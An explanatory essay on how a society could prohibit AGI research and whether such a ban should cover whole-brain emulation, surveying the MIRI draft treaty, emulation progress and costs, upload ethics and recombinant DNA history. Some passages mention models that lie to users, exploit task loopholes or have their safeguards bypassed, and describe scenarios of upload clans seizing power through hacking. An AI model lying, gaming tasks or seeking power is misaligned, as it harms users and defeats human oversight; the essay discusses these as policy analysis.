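# How a society could prohibit dangerous research, from artificial general intelligence to whole-brain emulation

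## What research would be forbidden, and what does forbidding it mean?

A research prohibition is a rule that forbids a line of scientific or technical work and has no end date. Governments have restricted parts of biology, weapons research and cryptography, mostly by milder means. Some people now want to prohibit research toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which raises the question of whether the prohibition should also cover copying human brains into software. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence. That November, a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, published a draft treaty with the same aim. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial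 Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out what states would have to forbid, permit and inspect.

AGI means an AI system that performs at human level across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means a system substantially more capable than humans at all of them. Scher and colleagues mainly want to prevent superintelligence, because they think a misaligned one, whose goals conflict with what people want, would plausibly cause human extinction. But they would stop the work before AGI, since an AGI that could do AI research might produce superintelligence within months or a few years. Much of the difficulty in forbidding the research arises because both definitions describe what a finished system can do, which doesn't help an official decide whether a particular experiment would lead to such a system.

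### Emulating a brain

Whole-brain emulation, another route to a machine that thinks as people do, is a computer model that copies one brain's structure closely enough to behave as that brain would. An emulation of a particular person's brain is called an upload. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, laid out the engineering in a 2008 roadmap. The Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) brought thirty researchers together in Oxfordshire, and its organisers knew of no comprehensive assessment since the roadmap. Interest had revived as forecasts for AGI moved closer, and some researchers asked whether they could speed up emulation so that software minds based on human brains would exist in time to make AGI less dangerous.

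*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 2008 roadmap's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation matches the original's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the same internal chain of causes at some chosen level of biological detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on a person's diary would imitate the person's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none. A chatbot that imitates a dead relative is therefore not an upload, and a law against uploads would have no reason to cover it.

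Researchers first record the activity of as many neurons as they can in a living animal, using electrodes or microscopes that detect a glow from active cells, because they cannot tell from the wiring alone how a neuron responds to its inputs. After the animal dies, they fix the brain chemically to preserve its structure, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image every slice with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice. People then check the tracing for neurons that the software has wrongly split or merged. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections.

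Next, researchers give each neuron a set of equations. In a simple and common kind, the neuron adds up incoming signals, the total leaks away over time, and the neuron fires when the total passes a threshold. More detailed kinds track the ion channels in the cell's membrane. Researchers also give each synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, a strength and a sign, exciting or inhibiting. Where recordings exist, they adjust these numbers until the model's neurons fire as the animal's did. Finally, they run the whole network on a computer and connect it to a simulated body, so that its actions change what it senses. Nobody knows how much detail is enough. Hormones and the glial cells that surround neurons may matter too.

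### How far emulation has come

Brain mapping is furthest along in the fruit fly. In 2024, a consortium published the wiring of an adult female's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In September 2026, the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* announced a map of the male's brain and nerve cord, which together have 166,700 neurons. The male map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even with AI helping with the tracing, and anyone may download it.

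Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a model that a group at Berkeley built from the map of the female fly's brain. When the researchers fed simulated sugar signals to its taste neurons, activity spread through the network much as it does in a live fly that is about to eat. The model also reproduced one grooming behavior. It did not fly, court or learn, and the group had silenced most of the virtual brain so that the silenced part would not interfere.

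In March 2026 Eon Systems connected that model to a virtual fly body. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that every 15 milliseconds the program passes the body's contacts with food or dust to the brain model, reads a handful of the neurons that drive movement, and converts their activity into steering, speed, grooming or feeding. The virtual fly walks toward food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. The company acknowledges that its engineers chose by hand how strongly a given neuron turns the body, that separate controllers trained to imitate flies produce the walking, and that learning is largely missing.

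A video of a simulated fly walking realistically is weak evidence of emulation, and a video of a talking person would be too. Tuthill (2026) and three colleagues at the University of Washington showed this in August in *The digital sphinx*. They connected the connectome of a roundworm, which has some 300 neurons and no legs, to a simulated fly body, and trained an artificial network to translate between the two. The result walked like a fly but had no biological meaning. Checking the inside of the model gives better evidence. The science journalist 许 (2026), in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, reported such a check from a neuroscience conference that autumn. Researchers had linked each of the fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and thousands of bristles and other receptors to sensory neurons. When they prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, the neurons that carry commands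 down from the brain showed patterns similar to those in living flies making similar movements.

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, some 500 times as many as a fly's. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and that proofreaders were still working through a small fraction of those neurons. Scientists at the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions have simulated the whole mouse cortex at rest, neuron by neuron, on the Fugaku supercomputer, but they had no measured wiring diagram of a whole cortex to use. Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross said in M2now's *Flies In The Machine* that the company aims to build a complete mouse emulation and then lay the groundwork for human-scale emulation.

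The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The largest sample of it mapped at the level of synapses is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and people had fully proofread 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 cells. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with all 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, the chips that also train AI. Schons explains that this was not an emulation, because the team inferred the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The model simulated about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of natural speed.

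A lack of data holds the field back more than a lack of computing power. The first worm connectome, from 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Schons calculates that to map a whole brain for a billion dollars, the cost would have to fall to $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit that develops mapping methods, attributed more than 95% of the cost of a mouse connectome to human proofreading, so software that proofreads would make mapping much cheaper. A 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate put proofreading alone at $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now expects the first mouse map to cost between $100 million and the low hundreds of millions.

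Scanning a human brain is still far harder than scanning a mouse brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that 20 electron microscopes would take about four years to scan a mouse brain, or 80 microscope-years, and that a human brain is 2,400 times larger. At the same speed, a human brain would take 192,000 microscope-years. Newer methods that swell the tissue until ordinary light microscopes can resolve it may cut that total sharply.

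Schons guesses that a convincing mouse emulation could arrive in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s, though the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer. He puts the cost of the human emulation at tens of billions of dollars. That looks low given his own extrapolation from the mouse, which puts the first human connectome alone at about $100 billion. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also gives a timeline of a few decades. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains. Uploads of particular people would come later, if at all.

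### What makes a line of research intractable

People who want to forbid AGI research usually argue that safety will come too late, and seldom that nobody could ever make AGI safe. A line of research is intractable, in this sense, if there is no good reason to expect its dangers to become manageable before it succeeds. Judging this requires forecasting the date C when researchers build the dangerous thing and the date S when they can control it. The research is intractable if C is too likely to come before S, and the threshold depends on how much harm would follow.

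In these terms, the purpose of a ban is to delay C while safety research continues. A ban that also stopped safety research would delay both C and S, and might gain nothing. The judgement may also need to change, since either forecast may turn out wrong.

For superintelligence, Scher and colleagues judge that C is on course to come first. Developers do not write an AI system's behaviour line by line. An automated process sets hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give the system a chosen goal. Easier problems than controlling a superintelligence also remain unsolved. Users can still get past a model's safeguards by how they word their requests, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite developers' efforts. These are reasons to doubt S, though Scher and colleagues say they do not defend their claim in full. Their case for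 a halt does not depend on it, because they argue that even a 10% chance of extinction, which is close to many expert estimates, would be unacceptable. Someone could accept that argument and still think safety will more likely than not arrive in time.

The main objection is that AI systems could do the safety research themselves, so S would advance along with C. Scher and colleagues answer that early AGIs may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, that stronger ones would be more dangerous to create, and that people would need to trust or control these systems before using their work. These are good reasons not to bet heavily on the plan, but they don't show that it would fail.

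The answer is different for emulation, at least for now. If human emulation is decades away, there is far more time for S, and the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours expects, in *Whole brain emulation*, that emulations of simple animals will give some warning. Anyone who calls emulation intractable today would have to argue that its problems will resist decades of work, or that AI will shorten those decades.

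### Four kinds of restriction

Public argument often runs together four rules that differ in what they forbid and for how long.

A product ban forbids people to build, sell or use a finished technology but allows research on it. A country could make it a crime to run an emulation of a human brain and still fund research that maps the human cortex. Such a ban works best where it is acceptable to catch the first offender after the fact. It is poorly suited to superintelligence if Scher and colleagues are right that humanity might not recover from a first failure.

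A ban on research applies earlier than a ban on a product, because it covers the experiments and algorithms from which the product would come. Doing the work is an offence even if it never leads to a product. Lawmakers can still apply different rules to different parts of a field. Restricted research is the general term for work under special rules. It includes prohibited research, which no one may do, and controlled research, which people may do if they declare it and accept monitoring.

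A moratorium forbids research, a product or both until a stated date, or until stated conditions hold. The best-known calls for prohibition are calls for a moratorium. The signatories of the 2025 statement want superintelligence forbidden until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their proposed halt once controls on misuse are strong and alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, has a years-long record of success. Such a moratorium can differ little from a permanent ban, because if nobody can agree on whether a condition holds, it may continue indefinitely without anyone having decided that it should.

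Licensing leaves the work lawful for those who obtain permission. The draft treaty uses it for mid-sized AI training runs, with size measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run uses. The draft bans training new models above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, requires approval and monitoring between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and requires no approval below 10<sup>22</sup>. It also forbids research on better general-purpose algorithms but lets people keep using today's AI. The draft thus combines bans with licensing, all subject to exit conditions, and people can sensibly support one part and oppose another.

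Governments can also slow a field without forbidding anything. In 2025, American groups working toward a mouse connectome lost federal grants in a dispute unrelated to the dangers of emulation, according to The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*. Losing a grant can end a project just as a ban can, but anyone with other funding is still allowed to resume the work.

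### Why research is the hardest thing to govern

Research can involve very few people. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The field is so small that one neuroscientist, Philip Shiu, was first author of the Berkeley fly model, worked on Eon's embodied fly and co-wrote the 2025 report. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI research. They count this in favour of their plan, since governments could interview and keep track of so few people. But this applies only to people the authorities already know about, and a new group of ten is much harder to notice than a new data centre.

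It is also hard to tell in advance which work matters. Nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system or which biological details an emulation needs, so a study of glial cells might prove essential or irrelevant. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was first shown to work on translation, so a censor reading the research plans would have had little reason to object. Yet by an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, it cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

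Scher and colleagues think that restricting only computing hardware, which inspectors can count, would fail because the computing needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year on the historical trend. A system that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train today would take 10<sup>24</sup>/3<sup>t</sup> after t years, which drops below 10<sup>22</sup>, the lowest level the draft would monitor, after about 4.2 years. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but eventually they would be monitoring home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong. They would therefore restrict research too, though they concede that this is "normally a bad idea". The calculation assumes that the trend would continue during a halt. If better algorithms come largely from experiments on big machines, a cap on training would slow the trend too, and the case for forbidding research would weaken.

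Copying makes matters worse, because no later prohibition could recall the copies. Three days after the male fly connectome was announced, 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026) reported that a master's student using the AI model GPT-6 had got the fly airborne in the video game Minecraft in two days. By October, developers had also wired the map up to play Doom and trade Bitcoin, according to Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026). These stunts have little scientific value, for the reasons the worm-driven fly showed, but they demonstrate how easily others can reuse a result that took 44 years of labour.

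Physical limits still offer some protection against human brain emulation. A gaming computer can run a model of a fly's brain, but Schons estimates that even the simplest human-scale model would need about 20,000 graphics processors. Its wiring would also have to be mapped from real brain tissue, using microscopes that someone must buy and house. Such limits offer less protection against AI research, where a better training algorithm may fit in a few pages.

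## Would a ban on AGI have to cover brain emulation as well?

A faithful emulation of a human brain could do any mental work that a person can, so it would count as AGI, but a ban written with today's AI in mind could miss it. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a hypothetical case. After a series of AI disasters in the late 2030s, governments forbid any system more advanced than the leading model of 2030. The ban holds for decades while brain scanning and modelling slowly improve. By 2080 a company is close to reaching AGI by emulation. It is breaking no law, because nothing it has made so far beats the 2030 model on the regulators' benchmarks.

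Whether lawmakers should close this gap in advance depends on what emulation would do. It might give AI developers the knowledge that a ban is meant to keep from them. Uploads might gain the kind of power people fear AGI would have, and they might suffer. On the other hand, some of the people who most want to halt AGI want time to develop uploading, and a ban on both would prevent that.

### What half-finished emulation could teach AI developers

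In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) compared three routes to AGI: devising the algorithms from scratch, borrowing key features of the brain's design, and copying a particular person's brain. Eth plotted expected safety against similarity to the human brain as a J-shaped curve, with brain-inspired AGI at the bottom. Safety first falls as the design becomes more brain-like, because a brain's messy design makes a system harder to align with any chosen values. It then rises steeply close to a full copy, because the copy retains compassion and other human values.

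TsviBT (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, makes a similar argument against all emulation research. TsviBT accepts that a true human emulation would be worth its risks, but argues that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems in creating one would be harmful. A project that makes real progress is, in TsviBT's view, much more likely to stop inside that range than to get past it. The percentages are illustrative, and TsviBT, who is not a neuroscientist, describes these opinions as mostly recent.

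The argument is that researchers will be able to reproduce some of what makes brains intelligent long before they can reproduce all of it, because some parts of a brain are much easier to study than others. For example, they understand fast electrical signals better than the slow chemical changes behind learning. TsviBT calls an incomplete reproduction a partial brain emulation. It need not resemble a person, and could be as small as an accurate long-term simulation of one neuron. AI developers are good at finding uses for such pieces, and can fill the gaps with machine learning. But training a system to be useful is easier than training it to be human, so the finished hybrid would be more capable and less like a person.

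A secret project might avoid this by completing a human emulation without a leak, but TsviBT doubts that an isolated group could solve so large a problem. Researchers could also copy only the brain's electrical activity and leave out learning. That emulation might be accurate for thirty seconds, which would make it about as useful as a language model. TsviBT thinks this is no coincidence, because anyone who can build an emulation worth having could have built something dangerous some time earlier.

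There is little historical evidence on whether brain emulation research would speed up AGI. TsviBT's impression is that few ideas have passed from neuroscience into AI, which could mean that AI developers have little to learn from brains or that neuroscience has not yet got far enough. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by about a day. At that rate, the next grant would make little difference, but a whole programme could matter more, because the tens of billions of dollars that Schons expects a human emulation to cost would bring AGI forward by months or even a couple of years. If TsviBT is right, the rate would also rise as the work approached success.

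The AI startup Flourish would presumably use whatever brain-emulation researchers published. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that the company wants to build brain-inspired models because, by its estimate, a server graphics card uses about 30 times more energy than the brain to process information. TsviBT quotes one of its neuroscientists as wanting data to help discover the brain's "core algorithm". With $500 million, Flourish might also discover much of the same material without emulation researchers, which makes their contribution to the danger smaller.

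Steven Byrnes, who studies what neuroscience can contribute to AI safety, agrees with TsviBT about projects to build a human emulation, but he defended brain mapping in the debate below TsviBT's post. He thinks the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, and that this algorithm is the part of the brain that would help AI developers. Neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, so he argues that a map of the whole brain would add little. A map also shows the brain at a single moment, so it reveals more about what an animal has learned than about how it learns.

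Innate drives, such as those behind loneliness and compassion, come from a different part of the brain, which contains a few thousand small groups of neurons. Laboratories characterise about ten of these groups a year, so characterising them all would take centuries at the present pace. A connectome would help laboratories choose which groups to study first. Byrnes thinks understanding these drives could help people give AI good motives while doing little to make it more capable.

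TsviBT is unsure about mapping on its own, but distrusts this kind of reasoning. AI safety researchers have often accepted a little acceleration of AI in exchange for progress on safety, and TsviBT thinks they sped up AI without making much of that progress. Byrnes replied that this is a reason to examine each proposal sceptically rather than reject them all. That seems right, and it suggests that a law could treat mapping more leniently than research into how the cortex learns. But officials would have to tell the two apart, and TsviBT doubts that even specialist grantmakers can.

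Another commenter thought the worry didn't matter, because if governments ban AGI, nobody can use what researchers learn from emulation, and if they don't, companies will build superintelligence anyway. TsviBT answered that a ban is hard to sustain because people can work on theory with very little computing power, and that emulation research would give them a legal way to do it.

A rough calculation supports TsviBT. In 2020 the researcher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that matching the brain's cognitive work takes about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. At that rate, a brain uses roughly 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in its first twenty years (about 6.3 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds). That is below the 10<sup>24</sup> at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would forbid training, though the treaty would still require approval. The estimate could be wrong by orders of magnitude, and the calculation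 leaves out whatever evolution built in beforehand. Still, if someone worked out how the brain learns, a limit chosen for today's methods might not stop them. Spillover from emulation therefore matters more under a ban on AGI than without one.

### Minds that their owners can copy

The economist Robin Hanson described an economy run by uploads in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. Once companies can copy a good worker like any other file, they keep making copies until renting an upload costs less than hiring a person. Uploads then do almost all the work, and Hanson estimates that they generally think about a thousand times faster than people. Some humans live on their investments in upload companies.

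Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* calls this too optimistic, because uploads that much smarter than people should also find a way to take the investment income. Humans would then die out unless the uploads chose to support them. The article also disputes Hanson's view that uploads would be worthy successors, partly because he expects them to live in a few giant cities, where a handful of bombs could kill them all.

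Uploads could also help someone seize a state. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon pointed out that an owner could save an upload in a convenient frame of mind and restart it from that point whenever its views changed. Many copies of one person would also cooperate more easily than strangers, and such a clan might take over through business or hacking. Shulman's 2010 paper called these groups superorganisms, because their members might accept deletion for the good of the group. Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg argued in 2013 that much depends on computer security. If hackers can easily steal computing time, a clan can multiply on other people's machines.

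The first uploads would be too slow and expensive for most of this. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one emulation would need the computing capacity of about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $40,000 an hour to run. The forecast it uses puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 40 million H100s at the end of 2026, enough for 2,000 emulations if the chips did nothing else.

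Speed is also limited, because the program has to update every neuron 10,000 times per simulated second, and all the chips must finish one update before any can start the next. The arithmetic for each update takes about 11 microseconds. Running at ten times human speed would leave only 10 microseconds per update, so the practical limit is about five times human speed. An hour of an upload's thought would cost at least $8,000, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time.

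These figures assume that engineers must simulate neurons in considerable detail. If they could compress an upload to Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, about 15 chips could do its arithmetic, and the same 40 million chips could run more than two million uploads. Nobody knows whether a compressed upload would still think like the original person.

According to the same analysis, emulations would have little economic power because ordinary AI would outclass them at almost any cognitive task. But that assumes AI keeps improving. Under a successful ban on AGI, emulations might be the only human-level minds that anyone could copy. Running twenty copies of a government's best weapons designer would cost about $7 billion a year, which a large state could afford.

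Almost all of this danger comes from running uploads rather than from studying brains. Lawmakers could therefore ban running human emulations, or limit the number of copies and their speed, while allowing the research to continue. This would work best while an upload needs a data centre. If 15 chips were enough, the authorities would have much more trouble finding offenders, and the case for restricting the research itself would be stronger.

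### What people might do to an emulation

In a 2014 paper on what researchers would owe the creatures they emulate, Sandberg advised them to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original, and to treat it accordingly. Researchers would then treat an emulated mouse at least as carefully as a laboratory mouse. That suggests something like the licensing of animal experiments, since most countries regulate work on mice without forbidding it. Sandberg also warned, as Bradley and Saad note, that developing emulation may require painful experiments on living animals.

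In 2021, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a much stricter rule, a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He feared that people could cause suffering on an enormous scale before they understood what they were doing. Governments could revise the rule, or lift it early, as knowledge improved.

Metzinger's moratorium would probably cover a mouse emulation, since a working copy of a conscious brain is one of the most likely ways to create artificial consciousness. It would not obviously cover mapping a dead brain. If Schons is right that human emulation will arrive in the late 2040s at the earliest, the moratorium could expire just as it becomes possible to emulate a human brain.

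Bradley and Saad make the most detailed case, through the story of an emulation called Emma. In their 2080 scenario, a company creates her by combining brain scans from thousands of volunteers. Emma is incoherent at first, and for a long time her mind is like that of someone dreaming or psychotic. Eventually she thinks as well as a human adult. To find out whether she is safe, the company tricks her into believing that she has escaped, watches what she does, erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again, deleting many copies in the process. It then sells her, including in special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

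Bradley and Saad list ten ways the company plausibly wrongs Emma. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys copies of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, spies on her, exploits her, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political voice. Several of these are ordinary safety precautions, so making Emma safer for humans tends to make her life worse. For example, the makers of a powerful mind will want to know, before they release it, how it behaves when it thinks nobody is in control, and the obvious way to find out is to deceive it.

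Bradley and Saad argue that giving Emma enough pleasure to make her life good on balance would not undo the wrongs the company did to her, and that a later copy's happiness would not compensate a copy the company had deleted. Making Emma want to serve would not solve the problem either, because she begins as a mixture of human brains and the company could instil that wish only through the manipulation they object to. Manipulation would also taint her consent, since the company would have to start shaping her before she could give it.

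Bradley and Saad concede that Emma might not be conscious. But they think it would be unreasonable to put the chance that her interests matter as much as a human's below 1%, and that even a 1% chance would be enough to require a justification, given how much she goes through. In the story, one stage of testing fits ten million years of experience into less than two calendar years. At five times human speed and 20,000 chips per emulation, that would take about 20 billion H100-equivalents, some 500 times the present world stock. So the first real emulations would probably be few, and an ethics board could monitor a few minds. Bradley and Saad's objections would still apply to each of them, but scale would be a weaker reason for a ban in the early years.

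Bradley and Saad apply these objections to advanced AI as well. They cite a 2020 survey in which half of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned toward the view that future AI systems could be conscious, while 22% rejected it or leaned against it. Emulation differs mainly in that the evidence of consciousness would be stronger and the kinds of suffering more familiar. A government that wanted to prevent artificial suffering would have little reason to ban emulation but not AI.

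Uploads might instead feel nothing, in which case none would suffer in the laboratory. But Scientific American points out that if unconscious uploads replaced humanity, the experiences that make life worth living would disappear. Uncertainty about whether uploads would be conscious is therefore a reason not to run them in large numbers.

### Uploading as the purpose of a halt

The best reason to exempt emulation comes from people who think AGI will kill everyone. According to a footnote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the institute's leading figures Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky believed that humanity should first make people smarter, for example by uploading them, and leave alignment to those smarter people rather than attempt it at its current level of ability. On this view, ordinary researchers might not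 solve alignment however long a ban lasted, so a ban that also stopped every means of producing smarter researchers might never be safe to lift.

Eth gives several reasons to trust uploads more than an AGI written from scratch. Nobody knows how to specify fairness or happiness to a machine, but an upload of a decent person would already care about them. Psychologists and psychiatrists have some experience recognising dangerous people, and the public could insist on uploading people of unusual intelligence and integrity. An upload would also struggle to improve its own tangled brain quickly, so humans would have more time to stop one that went wrong.

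Nick Bostrom had objected that AGI written from scratch would eventually be more powerful than any upload, so if emulation came first, humanity would face two dangerous transitions instead of one. Eth replied that the transition to AGI is the more dangerous one, and that uploads could manage it better than biological humans could.

In her talk, Salamon imagines a country that is four years ahead of its rivals and runs its uploads at a thousand times human speed, which would give it the equivalent of four thousand years to work on safety. At the fivefold limit it would have twenty years, which is far less but could still matter. Progress toward emulation may also be easier to judge than progress on alignment. As one commenter on TsviBT's post argued, people of ordinary intelligence can test whether an emulated mouse behaves like a mouse.

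But an inaccurate upload may not be trustworthy. Eth expects small errors to do little harm because brains are resilient. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* suggests that this is true of only some brain processes. The fast signalling between neurons may tolerate errors, since people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The slower processes that govern learning and mood look more delicate, since common drugs and even a single genetic difference can affect them. An upload with slightly wrong learning rules might start out as the original person and gradually become someone else. Making it more intelligent would change it much more than any drug does. With known methods, the scan would also kill the volunteer.

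Byrnes raises the separate problem that smarter people would be better at building AGI as well as at making it safe. A ban that held would solve much of this problem, but smarter people might also be better at evading it. TsviBT also hopes to raise human intelligence, but by means other than emulation. MIRI's footnote mentions uploading only as an example of how to do this, so a ban on emulation need not defeat the purpose of a halt if biological enhancement works.

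Timing is perhaps the plan's greatest weakness. Around the time of MIRI's statement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave uploading a 1% chance of coming before AGI. Only a long halt would change that. If human emulation is 25 years away and a ban has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, the ban has about a 28% chance of lasting long enough. If the yearly chance of collapse is 1%, that rises to about 78%.

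Advanced AI could shorten the wait for a human brain emulation. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, AGI-level tools could produce one in six months to a year or more. But a government could use such tools only if it imposed the halt after they existed, which is later than Scher and colleagues want.

MIRI's more recent arguments for a halt do not depend on uploading. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, argued that the world needs time to develop safe AI practices. MIRI's *Announcing* (June 2026) promoted its sample treaty as showing that a global halt on frontier AI is possible. The treaty's suggested conditions for ending the halt concern alignment research and protection against misuse. Soares and Yudkowsky may well still hope for uploads, but a government could adopt the treaty without sharing that hope.

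### Four policies

Any restriction on emulation could also hold back medicine. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to collect data for five years and train a model of the human brain on it, though its usefulness and feasibility are in question. Other researchers have used a supercomputer to simulate the brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease. Better imaging also has uses outside brain research, such as detecting landmines. Scientific American concludes that the benefits of these fields probably outweigh the risks of uploading in the near term, but that some work may eventually need to be restricted.

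Lawmakers could ban emulation along with AGI. Bradley and Saad suggest a global moratorium on AI and emulation systems more advanced than today's until there is an adequate plan for controlling them and treating them well. They admit that this may be unrealistic, and also suggest legal protections, taxes on mistreatment, and narrower bans on designs that show signs of consciousness. A ban need not cover all of neuroscience. Even TsviBT thinks ordinary brain research is unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations soon, and objects mainly to projects that aim at a whole human brain. A ban on such projects would spare most medical research, but it would close off uploading as a way to end the halt on AGI.

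A government that shared MIRI's 2024 hopes might instead fund emulation while banning AGI. One of TsviBT's critics recommends this, but TsviBT replies that emulation research is AGI research. Eth would support faster emulation only if it gained substantially on brain-inspired AGI. He therefore favours nanoscale probes that could observe synapses in a living brain, because emulation needs enormous detail, while brain-inspired AGI needs a better grasp of principles. But the probes would help with both, so funding them is a bet that emulation would benefit more. Betting public money on this is risky because Eth considers brain-inspired AGI the most dangerous outcome.

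As a compromise, the same critic would allow emulation in a fixed order, starting with flies, then mice and small primates, before attempting a human. This would reveal errors while the stakes were lower, but it would not stop the spillover. TsviBT points out that someone else could take the mouse emulation, enlarge its cortex many times over and train the result. The company in Bradley and Saad's story also works up through flies, mice and monkeys, and it still creates Emma.

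Ordering research by the kind of knowledge it produces looks more promising. Following Byrnes, regulators could encourage mapping the brain regions behind innate drives and hold back work on how the cortex learns. Eckersley and Sandberg also thought that the danger depends on the order of the research, and tentatively suggested that it may be safer to scan brains before fully understanding them. They thought emulation would be safer if it arrived early, while computers were still slow enough to make its effects more gradual, which is a reason against simply delaying the whole field.

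Finally, lawmakers could leave emulation alone because AGI is so far ahead. This is the easiest policy to defend today, because the emulation field is small and slow, and the estimated spillover into AGI from its current budgets is tiny. If AGI arrives first, rules about emulation will have made little difference to it.

But a ban on AGI is meant to prevent that, and the longer it succeeds, the weaker this reason becomes. A five-year moratorium could safely ignore emulation. A prohibition meant to last for decades could leave brain mapping unrestricted at first, but it should forbid running a human emulation without permission. It should also specify in advance what would trigger stricter rules. A convincing mouse emulation is an obvious trigger, though a discovery about how the cortex learns could matter sooner.

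## How have restrictions on biological research fared?

Governments have restricted biological research through criminal law, licensing and the withdrawal of grants, and biologists have sometimes stopped work voluntarily. Marchant and Pope (2009), in *The Problems with Forbidding Science*, drew on part of this record to argue that the law should forbid only research that poses the most severe and unavoidable risks, and should do so as narrowly as possible. They gave five reasons. Researchers can move to a country that allows the work. Legislators write imprecise rules about a subject that keeps changing. Nobody can predict where research will lead, so a ban also blocks discoveries that people would have wanted. Laws stay in force long after they are out of date. Politicians also use them for other purposes. Marchant and Pope preferred codes of conduct, limits on publication and pressure from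 colleagues.

Their advice can be checked against five cases: recombinant DNA, human cloning, embryo editing, experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, and mirror life. The last three changed a lot in 2025 and 2026.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing what they call recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He put the experiment off after colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread the genes. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

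The letter had no legal force, but according to Berg's later account, laboratories everywhere complied. The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with precautions that required stronger containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous. Researchers doing riskier work were also to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The scientists agreed that a few experiments, such as copying genes from the most dangerous pathogens, should not go ahead with the containment then available.

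The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines were binding on institutions it funded, and most companies followed them voluntarily. NIH began to relax them within a few years, as experiments revealed no harm. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by recombinant bacteria, which a permanent ban in 1974 would have prevented.

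Compliance was good but not perfect. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients with recombinant DNA, one in Israel and one in Italy, without his university's approval. NIH took away some of his grants.

Asilomar is weak evidence about a prohibition meant to last for decades, although people often cite it as proof that scientists can restrain themselves. The conditions were unusually easy. The field was small, much of its money came from one agency, and researchers gave up very little by waiting because they expected to resume work within months.

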